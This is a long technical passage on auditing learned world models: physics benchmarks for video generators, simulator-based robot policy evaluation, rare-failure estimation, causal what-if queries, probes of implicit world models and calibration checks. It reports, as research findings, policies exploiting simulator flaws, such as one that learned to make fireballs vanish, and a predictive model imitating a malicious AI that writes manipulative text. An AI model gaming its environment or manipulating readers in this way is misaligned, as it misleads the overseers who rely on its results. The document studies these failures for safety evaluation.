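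Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found other faults in the test. Of the 198 videos used for scoring, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement that wasn't part of the experiment. They corrected both and changed the scoring formula. Six newer models then scored between 25.3 and 34.8, and their ranking agreed only moderately with the original one (Kendall's τ = 0.46). A side check suggests that an audit run through a company's servers may not give the same result later. With the same prompts and scoring, Sora 2 got 40.6 in a single run from October 2025 and averaged 15.7 in April 2026.

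Even the corrected test compares each video with one real outcome, so it penalizes a video that shows a different but equally possible outcome. Generating many rollouts per scene would solve this, because the auditor could check where the real outcome falls among them.

Another solution is to use a world whose laws are completely known. For *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models from scratch on up to three million simulated clips of balls moving in two dimensions. For a ball rolling at constant speed, the largest main model's velocity error was 0.012 at speeds and sizes within the training range, barely above the 0.010 error introduced by measuring velocity from the video. Outside that range the error was 0.427, and neither more clips nor a larger model reliably reduced it.

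The models seemed to copy the nearest training example. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model could make a slow ball reverse for no reason. The models handled new combinations of familiar objects much better. The share of physically abnormal videos fell from 67% to 10% as the number of training combinations rose from 6 to 60, but the number of clips also rose tenfold, so it's unclear which increase helped. An auditor should record which physical quantities the training data covered, and over what range, because a rollout can leave that range without looking strange.

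These were small models in a cartoon world. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current video models on 40 experiments, using ratios like the one for the thrown ball. The best, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100, and the weakest scored 18.81. All eight scored above 93 on an experiment where water had to settle to the same level in connected vessels, but none earned any physics points on one where a block of ice melts with a stone inside it.

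The free-fall videos looked consistent but scored poorly on physics. All of them passed the screen for visual consistency, but their average score was 26.61. Consistency counts for 15% of the score, and passing requires at least 80 out of 100, so consistency contributed 12 to 15 points. The physics component must therefore have averaged only 14 to 17 out of 100. The measurements appear sound, since animations that the researchers drew to obey the laws of physics scored 97.53.

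World models are particularly weak at predicting physical contact, a weakness that matters most for robots. *WorldPhy* (2026) tested 13 world models on robot scenes and found persistent errors in what happens when objects touch and in what holds them up. In *Apple-π* (2026), video models generally did worse when several physical laws applied in turn than when only one did, because each stage had to start from the outcome of the previous one.

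Some benchmarks ask a multimodal language model to judge the physics, but such judges share some of the weaknesses they are supposed to detect. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes them as unreliable at judging whether objects continue to exist and remain solid. In the physics exam by Gao and colleagues, a language model agreed with a human's ranking of two videos 43% of the time, compared with 52% for direct measurement and 57% for a second human. The two humans also disagreed often, which is another reason to prefer measurements where possible.

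A video model may also represent physics more accurately internally than in the videos it generates. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found a clear signal of physical plausibility in the internal states of models whose videos violated physical laws. This signal might help developers repair a model, but a policy trained on the videos learns from their physical errors.

### Testing robot policies in a learned simulator

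Physical accuracy matters because developers comparing robot policies need to know whether a policy that succeeds in the simulator will also succeed in reality. In a closed-loop test, the policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next camera images, and the policy responds to them. The policy can therefore reach situations that no recording contains.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team fine-tuned the video model Veo 2 on robot data and used it to evaluate eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. Across the whole study, they compared the simulated results with more than 1,600 real trials. On familiar tasks, the simulator ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved.

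The team measured ranking errors by the mean maximum rank violation. Each policy's violation is the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there is none. The metric averages these violations over all policies, so swapping two nearly equal policies adds little to it. If three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 40% of the time and the simulator swaps the first two, the result is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or about 0.07.

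The team also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects, distracting toys or a coloured cloth, then built the same scenes for real. For the team's strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would hurt performance least and unfamiliar objects most. The rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation with real success rates was 0.86, though these figures rest on a handful of conditions. Episodes lasted only eight seconds, and objects in the simulator sometimes appeared from nowhere when the gripper touched something.

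A high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it ignores any constant error and depends on how different the policies are. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares eight policies that succeeded between 29.3% and 85.0% of the time in a conventional simulator. PrimeSim's own world model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. A rival world model had a correlation of 0.91, but it underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. Subtracting those errors gives predicted success rates of 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, which put the best policy last of the three and would have led a developer to choose the wrong one.

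Several other learned simulators make tasks too easy. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher success in its simulator than in reality on three of four tasks, and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both world models it compared also overestimated success. The error tends to be greatest for weak policies. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline world model showed robots completing tasks after they had missed the object. The fitted line for that model implies a predicted success rate of about 13% for a policy that really succeeds 5% of the time.

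*GroundedDream* (2026) attributes this optimism to training mainly on successful demonstrations. To test how severe it can be, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered the actions in successful demonstrations, replayed them in a conventional simulator to see which ones failed, and had a released world model rate each attempt. On one set of tasks, the model rated 79% of the 484 failures as likely successes. It was no better than chance at ranking a success above a failure.

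Training on the replayed attempts reduced the 79% to between 30% and 43% in four runs. The model from the first run then ranked a success above a failure 74% of the time, but it also misjudged 38% of the successes, compared with 31% for a control. On a harder set of tasks, the released model rated only 2.5% of failures as likely successes, but it also rated nearly all the successes as failures, so an auditor has to test both kinds of attempt.

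Some of the most impressive results come from an easier test, in which the world model receives each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so errors in the generated images cannot affect what the policy does. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used this test, and its predicted success rates for six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with real ones over 90 sessions each. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies in closed loop and still closely matched a real-world ranking, and the match improved as the number of trials rose.

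If only the absolute success rate is wrong in simulation, real trials can correct it. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 10,000 simulated trials, and in 100 scenes tested both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds 8 percentage points less often in reality. The corrected estimate is 62%. If the simulated and real outcomes match in 85 of the 100 scenes, the standard error is about 3.8 points, compared with 4.9 for the real trials alone, so the simulator adds as much precision as about 60 extra real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela et al., 2025) develops a correction of this kind.

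The gain depends on how closely simulated and real outcomes agree scene by scene. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), they agreed in 56% to 91% of paired episodes, depending on the policy. At 56%, the corrected estimate in the example would be less precise than an estimate from the real trials alone. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* argues that developers should validate a learned environment for its intended use. These results support that, since a simulator can be good enough to choose between two policies but still unfit to certify a failure rate.

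### When a world model states its uncertainty

A world model would be safer if it flagged its unreliable predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials* (Chua et al., 2018) trains an ensemble of networks that each predict a variance as well as a mean, which separates randomness in the environment from disagreement between the networks. For video, *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei et al., 2025) trains the model to give a confidence for each small patch of the image. *HaWMPO* (2026) uses a separate network to rate the reliability of every eight frames. The network learns from the differences between generated and recorded videos, but one of its four measures is image quality, which a sharp video of the wrong outcome would pass.

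Good calibration over one step does not guarantee good calibration over 100. Suppose a world model's error in a cart's movement is typically 1 cm per step. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and after 100 steps the position is off by about 10 cm. If they come from a wrong estimate of friction, they all have the same sign and add up to about 100 cm. The one-step predictions look equally well calibrated in both cases, but if rollouts draw a fresh error at each step, their spread will be ten times too narrow in the second case. Chua and colleagues describe a variant that helps, in which each rollout uses a single network throughout, so that network's mistakes persist. An auditor should compare stated uncertainty with actual errors separately at one step, at ten steps and at the full length of a rollout.

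### What zero failures can show

Suppose a policy completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3,000. That probability is about 5% when p is 1 in 1,000, so the trials cannot rule out failure rates up to about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n. A policy could therefore pass all 3,000 trials and still fail about ten times a day in a fleet of robots that performs the task 10,000 times a day.

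A simulator can run many trials quickly, but the upper limit on the failure rate then applies to the simulator, not the real world. If wet cups never slip in a world model, even a billion rollouts won't reveal that failure. The trials also have to be independent. If failures depend entirely on the starting scene, 100 rollouts from each of 30 scenes count as only 30 trials, and with no failures the upper limit is still nearly 10%.

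Searching for failures is more efficient than waiting for them. The DeepMind team generated hazardous scenes, used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to filter out unsuitable ones, and ran the robot policy in the rest. In one scene, the simulated robot closed a laptop with scissors on it, and the real robot did the same when the team rebuilt the scene with props. This kind of search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would occur.

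### Estimating what sampling cannot reach

Researchers have developed two ways to estimate rarer events, both for language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often small networks with one, two or four layers would produce a particular next token. They ran more than four billion random inputs to find the true probabilities and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method then estimated these probabilities from 65,536 runs, in which even the most common of the tokens would appear less than once on average.

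Importance sampling was the more successful approach. It searches for inputs that tend to produce the rare token, samples them more often than they naturally occur, and corrects for having done so:

estimate = average of [1 if the event occurs, otherwise 0] × p(x) / q(x)

Here p(x) is the natural probability of input x, and q(x) is the probability of sampling it. An input sampled 10,000 times more often than it naturally occurs gets a weight of 1/10,000.

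The alternative extrapolates from ordinary inputs. One version splits the network's final internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 runs into about four billion artificial ones. If the parts are not independent, the estimate will be wrong.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − log(p/q) − 1, which is zero when the two are equal. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. Penalizing underestimates more heavily is sensible for safety work. Importance sampling had smaller errors than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling will usually underestimate the risk if its search misses some of the dangerous inputs, and Wu and Hilton argue that extrapolation may be needed when those inputs are too hard to find.

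A developer tests a few thousand prompts, but users will send millions, and some of those will be worse than any the developer tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses the test prompts to forecast this risk. For each test prompt, the researchers estimate the probability p that it produces a harmful response and transform it to ψ = −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each of the highest ψ values, a method similar to the Hill estimator, and extend the line to estimate the highest risk to expect among many more prompts.

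Under this rule, every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies log p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a risk of 10^−8 and the worst of 1,000 a risk of 10^−6. The exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10^−4.5 for 10,000 prompts and about 10^−2.5, or 1 in 340, for a million. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across up to three orders of magnitude, and 86% of their predictions of the worst risk were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it does not cover users who deliberately search for failures.

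Neither method seems to have been tried on a learned simulator of the physical world. Importance sampling would need the natural probability of each starting scene and of each random draw inside the simulator. The probabilities of the draws are easier to get, since many video models start from noise with a known distribution. Long rollouts are harder to handle because the importance weights multiply across steps. If each step raises the average squared weight by 10%, 100 steps raise it nearly 14,000-fold, and most of the sampled rollouts contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

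The forecasting method would need a failure probability for each starting scene. With a language model, researchers can often calculate the probability of a specified response from its token probabilities, without sampling it. An auditor can't calculate the probability of "the robot drops the cup" this way in a simulator, so they would have to run each scene many times, and still could not distinguish a risk of 10^−6 from one of 10^−9.

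Both methods also need an automatic way to recognize failure. If one rollout in a million fails and the detector raises a false alarm once in 1,000 rollouts, it will raise 1,000 false alarms for every real failure. Even a perfect estimate would describe only the simulator, so before relying on it, the auditor would have to show that the simulator produces somewhat more common failures, such as near misses, as often as they happen in reality.

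### Why planners find the errors

A planner compares many plans, each a sequence of actions, inside the world model and picks the one with the best predicted result. That plan may be good, or the model may overrate its result. The more plans the planner compares, the more it favours overrated ones, just as best-of-n favours answers whose reward scores have large positive errors. Training a policy inside the world model has the same effect, because training reinforces whatever actions the model predicts will do well.

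In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies entirely inside a learned version of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. A setting called temperature controlled how random the predicted game was. The policy trained at a temperature of 0.1 survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the predicted game, where the monsters hardly ever fired, but only 193 in the real one, slightly worse than moving at random. The policy trained at 1.15 survived for 918 steps in the predicted game and 1,092 in the real one. In an earlier version, the policy learned to move in ways that made fireballs disappear as they formed.

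More randomness made the errors harder to exploit, but the researchers had to find the right amount by testing in the real game. Later work limits exploitation in other ways. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) uses short rollouts that start from real situations, so errors have little time to accumulate. *MOPO* (Yu et al., 2020) subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the world model is uncertain. The penalty works only as well as the uncertainty estimate, and a planner will steer toward any situation where the model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

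Policy rankings have the same weakness. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a simulator validated on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. The correlations above would not reveal this if all the policies had been trained outside the simulator.

The auditor therefore has to repeat the predictive check on the plans that the planner chooses. In an invented example, ordinary plans have an average predicted reward of 40 and an average real reward of 39, so the world model looks accurate. For the chosen plans, the averages are 90 and 55. Only the second comparison shows how the model will perform in use. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) applies this idea in a benchmark that trains policies inside each world model and then scores them in a conventional simulator. A conventional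 simulator is the safest place to start testing dangerous plans, although it has errors of its own.

The check's result no longer applies once the developer retrains the world model or the policy, because the planner will then choose different plans. Developers often add the failed plans to the training data, which should help with those errors but may be inefficient. Xu and colleagues compared equal numbers of failures from two sources and measured how much higher the retrained model rated successful actions than failing ones. The difference was 0.014 after training on a policy's own fresh failures and 0.124 after training on altered versions of successful attempts, which show what a different action would have led to from the same starting point.

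## Asking a world model what would happen if

Auditors often want to know what would happen in situations that nobody recorded, such as the car braking here or a truck blocking the road. A world model will produce a prediction for almost any such situation. But "what if" can mean several different things, so whether the prediction is right depends partly on which question it answers.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

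Suppose a developer trains a driving model on recordings of human drivers. In one moment out of ten, the drivers can see an obstruction ahead that the recording does not show. When there is an obstruction, our driver brakes with probability 90% and the driver in the next lane brakes with probability 80%. When there is no obstruction, the probabilities are 10% and 5%. Neither driver reacts to the other.

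An auditor who sees our car brake has evidence of an obstruction on the road. Our driver brakes for an obstruction in 9% of all moments (0.1 × 0.9) and without one in another 9% (0.9 × 0.1), so the chance of an obstruction is now one half. The chance that the other car brakes is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 42.5%.

If the auditor instead makes our car brake, whether or not the road is obstructed, the chance of an obstruction stays at 10%. The other car then brakes with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 12.5%. Statisticians write the observational probability as P(Y | X) and the interventional one as P(Y | do(X)).

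A counterfactual question concerns one particular occasion. If both cars braked, for example, we can ask whether the other car would have braked if ours had not. In this example it certainly would have, because its driver pays no attention to our car. A counterfactual keeps everything else about that occasion as it was, including any obstruction.

A model that has learned the recordings perfectly gives the observational answer: a 42.5% chance that the other car brakes when ours does, and 5.9% when ours doesn't. A planner using this model would conclude that braking slows the neighbouring traffic, when it has no effect.

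Driving software uses such what-if questions. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) answers "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" by conditioning its prediction on the planned path. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) predicts another driver's behaviour with and without our car and attributes the whole difference to our car. The paper acknowledges that a real driver may be braking for someone three cars ahead, but treats the simplification as a useful approximation.

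The same confusion can arise when a model generates its own actions. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a game with a prize in one box and a frog in the other. If the recorded players knew where the prize was, every box they opened contained it. A model that picks a box without this knowledge, but treats its choice as if a knowing player had made it, will predict a prize every time and be wrong half the time. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls these errors delusions and traces them to hidden factors that influence both actions and observations. If the model observes the hidden factor, conditioning on an action gives the same answer as intervening on it.

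An auditor should therefore find out who or what chose the recorded actions, and using what information. If a control program chose them using only inputs that the world model also receives, the problem doesn't arise. Human drivers and people operating robots remotely usually see more than the recording contains. The most direct check is to have a program choose some actions at random and compare the model's predictions with the outcomes only on those actions.

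Counterfactuals are harder to check. The auditor has to infer the hidden circumstances of the recorded occasion, keep the simulator's random draws the same, change the action and rerun the simulator. With fresh random draws, the result describes similar occasions instead of that one. Even unlimited trials may not settle the answer. Suppose a car skids in half of all trials on a wet road, whether the driver brakes gently or hard. The manner of braking may never matter, or each manner may cause a skid on exactly those occasions when the other would not. Both possibilities produce the same trial results, so an auditor cannot tell from the trials whether gentle braking would have prevented a particular skid.

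### Routes through Manhattan

To predict the result of a changed action, a model has to track the situation the action leads to. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents tests of this for worlds with a finite number of situations, or states, and fixed rules for moving between them.

The researchers show that a program can do well on the usual test, whether its next move is legal, while knowing nothing about the board. In their version of Connect-4, players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Telling two positions apart may require a long series of moves that is legal from one and illegal from the other. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result in formal language theory, such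 a series exists for any two states that are really different.

They built two tests on this idea. The compression test takes two histories that end in the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes histories that end in different states and compares the continuations that separate them under the model with those that actually separate them. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct ones that the model finds.

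The main experiment used Manhattan's street network, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The researchers generated turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides, then trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the next turn. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and one from random walks. All three learned to give directions between pairs of points they had not seen together. The model trained on true shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

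The researchers then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one, always leaving some way to reach the destination.

| | Shortest routes | Altered distances | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
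| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

They also tried to draw the map implied by each model's directions. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The map from the random-walk model had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Occasional errors could not explain this, because adding random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

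The random-walk model nevertheless coped well with detours, so a model with an incoherent map does not always fail. The other two models were trained on data in which taxis hardly ever left a sensible route, and they may have failed as much because of this narrow training as because they lacked a coherent map. Forcing detours is the more useful test for an auditor because it directly measures what happens after an intervention. Xu and colleagues ran the same kind of test with altered robot demonstrations.

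Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on artificial games did well on both tests and kept making legal moves after forced ones, while a model trained on championship games failed both tests. They also gave language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues allowed only one answer. But given two sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, scoring 0.21 for compression.

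These scores depend on a cutoff, because a trained network gives every continuation some probability and the researchers had to decide how much probability counts as accepting one. For the taxi models, they chose 1% per turn. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends their approach with adversarial sequences and avoids the cutoff.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

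Another way to test what a model has learned is to teach it a few new facts and see how it generalizes from them. If a network has learned that two Othello openings lead to the same board, anything it learns about one should carry over to the other. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. In its simplest version, they give every state a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled examples, and record its predictions for other inputs. After 100 rounds, each with new labels, they measure how consistently the network treats inputs with the same state alike and inputs with different states differently.

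They applied a version of the probe to planetary motion. A transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, explaining over 99.99% of their variation. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position. But when the researchers fine-tuned it on simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, it often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

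They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. After seeing the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment with simulated systems, a program searched for a formula that matched the predicted forces. It found a different formula in each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the program to Newton's law all five times.

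The five formulas are weaker evidence than they look. Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it built a different law for each sample, but the samples were random draws from one set of predictions. A formula search always returns some formula, so the results show only that no simple law fits the predictions.

The test also has an identifiability problem. Positions alone cannot determine the force on a light planet, because the force depends on the planet's mass but the orbit hardly does. The network therefore received two true forces from every test orbit, but the comparison method received the masses themselves. A further experiment with two bodies of similar mass is more convincing, because the network failed to recover the law there too.

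The probe's scores don't always match a network's ability to learn new tasks either. A transformer trained on Othello game records did no better on the probe than one with random weights, and it was worse at telling different boards apart. Yet after fine-tuning, it judged which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the one that started from random weights. Among the networks trained on games, those with higher probe scores tended to learn new tasks better.

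Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stronger models have since replaced. They gave each model 450 positions from an orbit and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor, although Newton's law presumably appeared many times in their training data.

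Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied directly in *From Kepler to Newton*, blaming the way the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own randomly initialized code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only partly, and a network must be able to measure distance to compute a force that depends on it. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to tolerate its own small errors.

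What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, a linear formula applied to its internal states recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well (R² about 0.9). With only two, such a formula recovered the force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Liu and colleagues call these the Keplerian and Newtonian models, because Kepler described orbits as ellipses and Newton explained them by a force.

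The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked it, but an intervention might reverse the ranking. If something knocked the planet into a new orbit, a force-based model could calculate its path from two positions after the knock, while a network fitting one ellipse to 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new. Liu and colleagues expect force-based models to do better outside their training data, but present this as speculation.

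Their reply gives a plausible cause for the original failure but doesn't show that the repaired network would pass the original test. They looked for the force inside the network, and information can be present there without affecting how the network learns a new task. Their orbits were also simpler, because the sun always had the same strength and so the force depended only on the planet's position.

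### Recovering a world model from an agent

Some AI agents have no separate world model to query. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such an agent is good enough at achieving a wide range of goals, its choices alone are enough to work out the probabilities that govern its environment.

The method gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. Suppose an auditor wants to know what probability a robot's world model assigns to a cup tipping over when pushed. The auditor asks the robot to push the cup 50 times, with the cup set upright between pushes. The robot must choose whether to aim for at most r tips or more than r, and show its choice by its first action. It completes the task if the number of tips matches that choice.

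If the cup tips 30% of the time, a competent robot bets on "more than 5" when r is 5 and on "at most 25" when r is 25. The better bet changes at r = 15, the smallest r for which "at most r" is more likely than not. The auditor raises r until the robot switches bets, then divides that r by 50 to get 0.30, without looking inside the network or watching any pushes.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. The agent must succeed at every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. If it manages this for goals with up to n steps, the estimate P̂ of a true probability P satisfies

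|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Fifty pushes take 101 steps, counting one for each push, one for each outcome and one for the opening choice. For P = 0.3, the error is at most 0.065 if the agent is perfect and 0.092 if δ is 0.5. The perfect agent's bound equals the standard error from observing 50 real pushes.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the cup tips once in 1,000 pushes, the same perfect agent could be off by 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of the true value would take goals with about 200,000 steps. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with limited skill or a limited horizon need not have learned unlikely transitions, and auditors often care most about those.

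The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that each state can be reached from every other, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. Richens and colleagues prove that the result does not hold for agents that care only about the next moment, because even a perfect one's behavior gives no information about the transition probabilities.

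The method can work even when agents fall short of the competence assumption. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, which made the bound useless, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This result is consistent with the taxi experiment. The theorem applies only to agents that succeed at many kinds of tasks, and finding shortest routes is just one kind, so a model can do it without a coherent map. The recovered probabilities describe what happens when the agent acts, so we can use them to answer questions about interventions, but not to tell which of two simultaneous changes caused the other.

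A variant of the theorem may be more useful for an audit. If an agent acts consistently on a mistaken picture of the world, the same queries recover that picture. An auditor could use them on a policy trained inside a learned simulator to find out which of the simulator's errors the policy had absorbed. This is only a proposal, and it would need a policy that accepts the artificial goals in the queries and actually pursues them.

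### When the condition is improbable

Auditors are often most interested in unlikely situations. But when they give a predictive model an unusual condition, it continues from the most probable explanation for that condition, which may not be the one they had in mind.

Suppose an auditor wants to test how a driving policy responds when the car ahead stops suddenly, and gives the world model a video in which that car's speed drops from 100 km/h to zero between two frames. Suppose also that real stops this abrupt occur in one clip in ten million, while one clip in 10,000 has missing frames, and one in 100 of those skips from moving traffic to a stationary queue. Such skips then occur in one clip in a million, so missing frames are ten times as likely an explanation as a real emergency. In about 91% of rollouts, the model would continue with an ordinary traffic queue, and the policy would pass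 without being tested on emergency braking.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem for language models. It treats a language model as predicting the text that its developers' data collection would pick up, so a prompt works like an observation. The model infers what sort of world would contain that text and predicts what comes next. This inference can run backwards in time. For example, news that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that the treasure is there today.

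In their chess example, the most likely explanation for an exceptionally strong game in 1990 was exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer. Likewise, a user who asks for a brilliant research paper, hoping for a prediction of what human experts would write, may get a prediction of what an AI would write. The researchers worry most that the imagined AI could be malicious and its paper designed to manipulate readers. The predictor's imitation could be dangerous even if the predictor itself is neither malicious nor especially capable.

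Adding detail to the request doesn't always help. Each new condition makes the intended explanation less probable, while a source that could fake all the evidence remains about as probable as before. With enough conditions, fakery becomes the better explanation. A model may also treat an improbable text as fiction, a joke, or a prompt written to test it.

An auditor can look for the problem by asking the model to fill in the causes. Hubinger and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 write an article on the future of AI, which ended by stating that an AI writer had written it. When they put the question of authorship at the top instead, the model gave the author's name as "Sophia". The article's text may have changed the model's prediction of its author, although fine-tuning could also have made the model more likely to describe itself as an AI. An auditor can also ask for the date, the publisher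 or the events leading up to a scene.

Most video world models only run forwards, but an auditor can start many rollouts from ordinary scenes, keep those in which the condition occurs, and look at what led to it. If cars "stop dead" mainly after a visual glitch, the condition doesn't mean what the auditor intended. For very rare conditions this takes too many rollouts, and it may work better to make the braking a little harder each time and look for a sudden change in what the model predicts next.

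Further observations can test a suspected explanation. A second camera angle showing smoke from the tyres would make missing frames a poor explanation. If adding it changes the predictions sharply, the earlier ones probably depended on missing frames. Hubinger and colleagues similarly suggest training on text labelled with its date and web address, so that a user can specify a genuine source. They acknowledge that labels can be wrong, and that asking a model for the cause only produces another prediction. If the model predicts that a manipulator would pose as an honest researcher, its answer will name the honest researcher.

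Their analysis is mostly theoretical, and they are unsure how well it describes chatbots trained further with human feedback. With simulators, an auditor can sometimes avoid the inference by intervening, which means setting the other car's speed to zero inside the model instead of presenting the stop as a camera observation. The model then doesn't have to infer why the car stopped, but it has to continue from a state that may be unlike anything in its training data, as the taxi models did after a detour.

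## Testing the audit on models with known flaws

When an audit finds nothing wrong, either the model is sound or the audit missed a flaw. Statisticians have the same problem with the software that fits their models, so they test it on simulated data, where they know the right answer. Auditors can similarly test an audit on models that someone has deliberately given a flaw.

### Simulation-based calibration

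A test on one simulated dataset can fail a correct program and pass a faulty one. Suppose the prior for an unknown mean μ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement varies around μ with variance 1. An analyst sets μ to 0 and simulates a measurement, which comes out at 2.5. The correct posterior has a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so its 90% interval runs from 0.09 to 2.41 and excludes the true value. If a programming error had set both variances to 10, the interval would run from −2.4 to 4.9 and include the true value.

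*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar example to argue for many simulations. In its procedure, the analyst draws a true parameter value from the prior, simulates a dataset from it, fits the model, and takes perhaps 99 draws from the posterior. The true value's rank is the number of draws below it, between 0 and 99. The analyst repeats this, say, 1,000 times and plots a histogram of the ranks.

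If the computation is correct, the true value and the 99 draws all come from the same distribution given the simulated data, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 numbers. With 20 bars, each should contain about 50 ranks, and random variation should leave 99% of bars between roughly 33 and 68.

As with the probability integral transform, a U shape means that the posteriors are too narrow, and a hump means that they are too wide. For example, if normal posteriors had half the correct standard deviation, 41% of the ranks would fall in the outermost tenth of the range. If high ranks are most common, the posterior draws are too low on average. Spikes at both ends can also mean that successive draws are too similar. The analyst can fix this by thinning the draws, for example by keeping only every tenth one.

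A program that ignored the data and returned draws from the prior would get a flat histogram, because the true values come from the prior too. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, detect this flaw by also ranking quantities that depend on the data, such as the probability that each parameter value gives to the simulated dataset. The true value usually gives its own dataset a higher probability than a random draw from the prior does, so its ranks pile up at the top and the histogram is no longer flat. Ranks also make interactions between parameters hard to examine. Yao and Domke (2023), in *Discriminative Calibration*, replace them with a classifier that learns which statistics to test.

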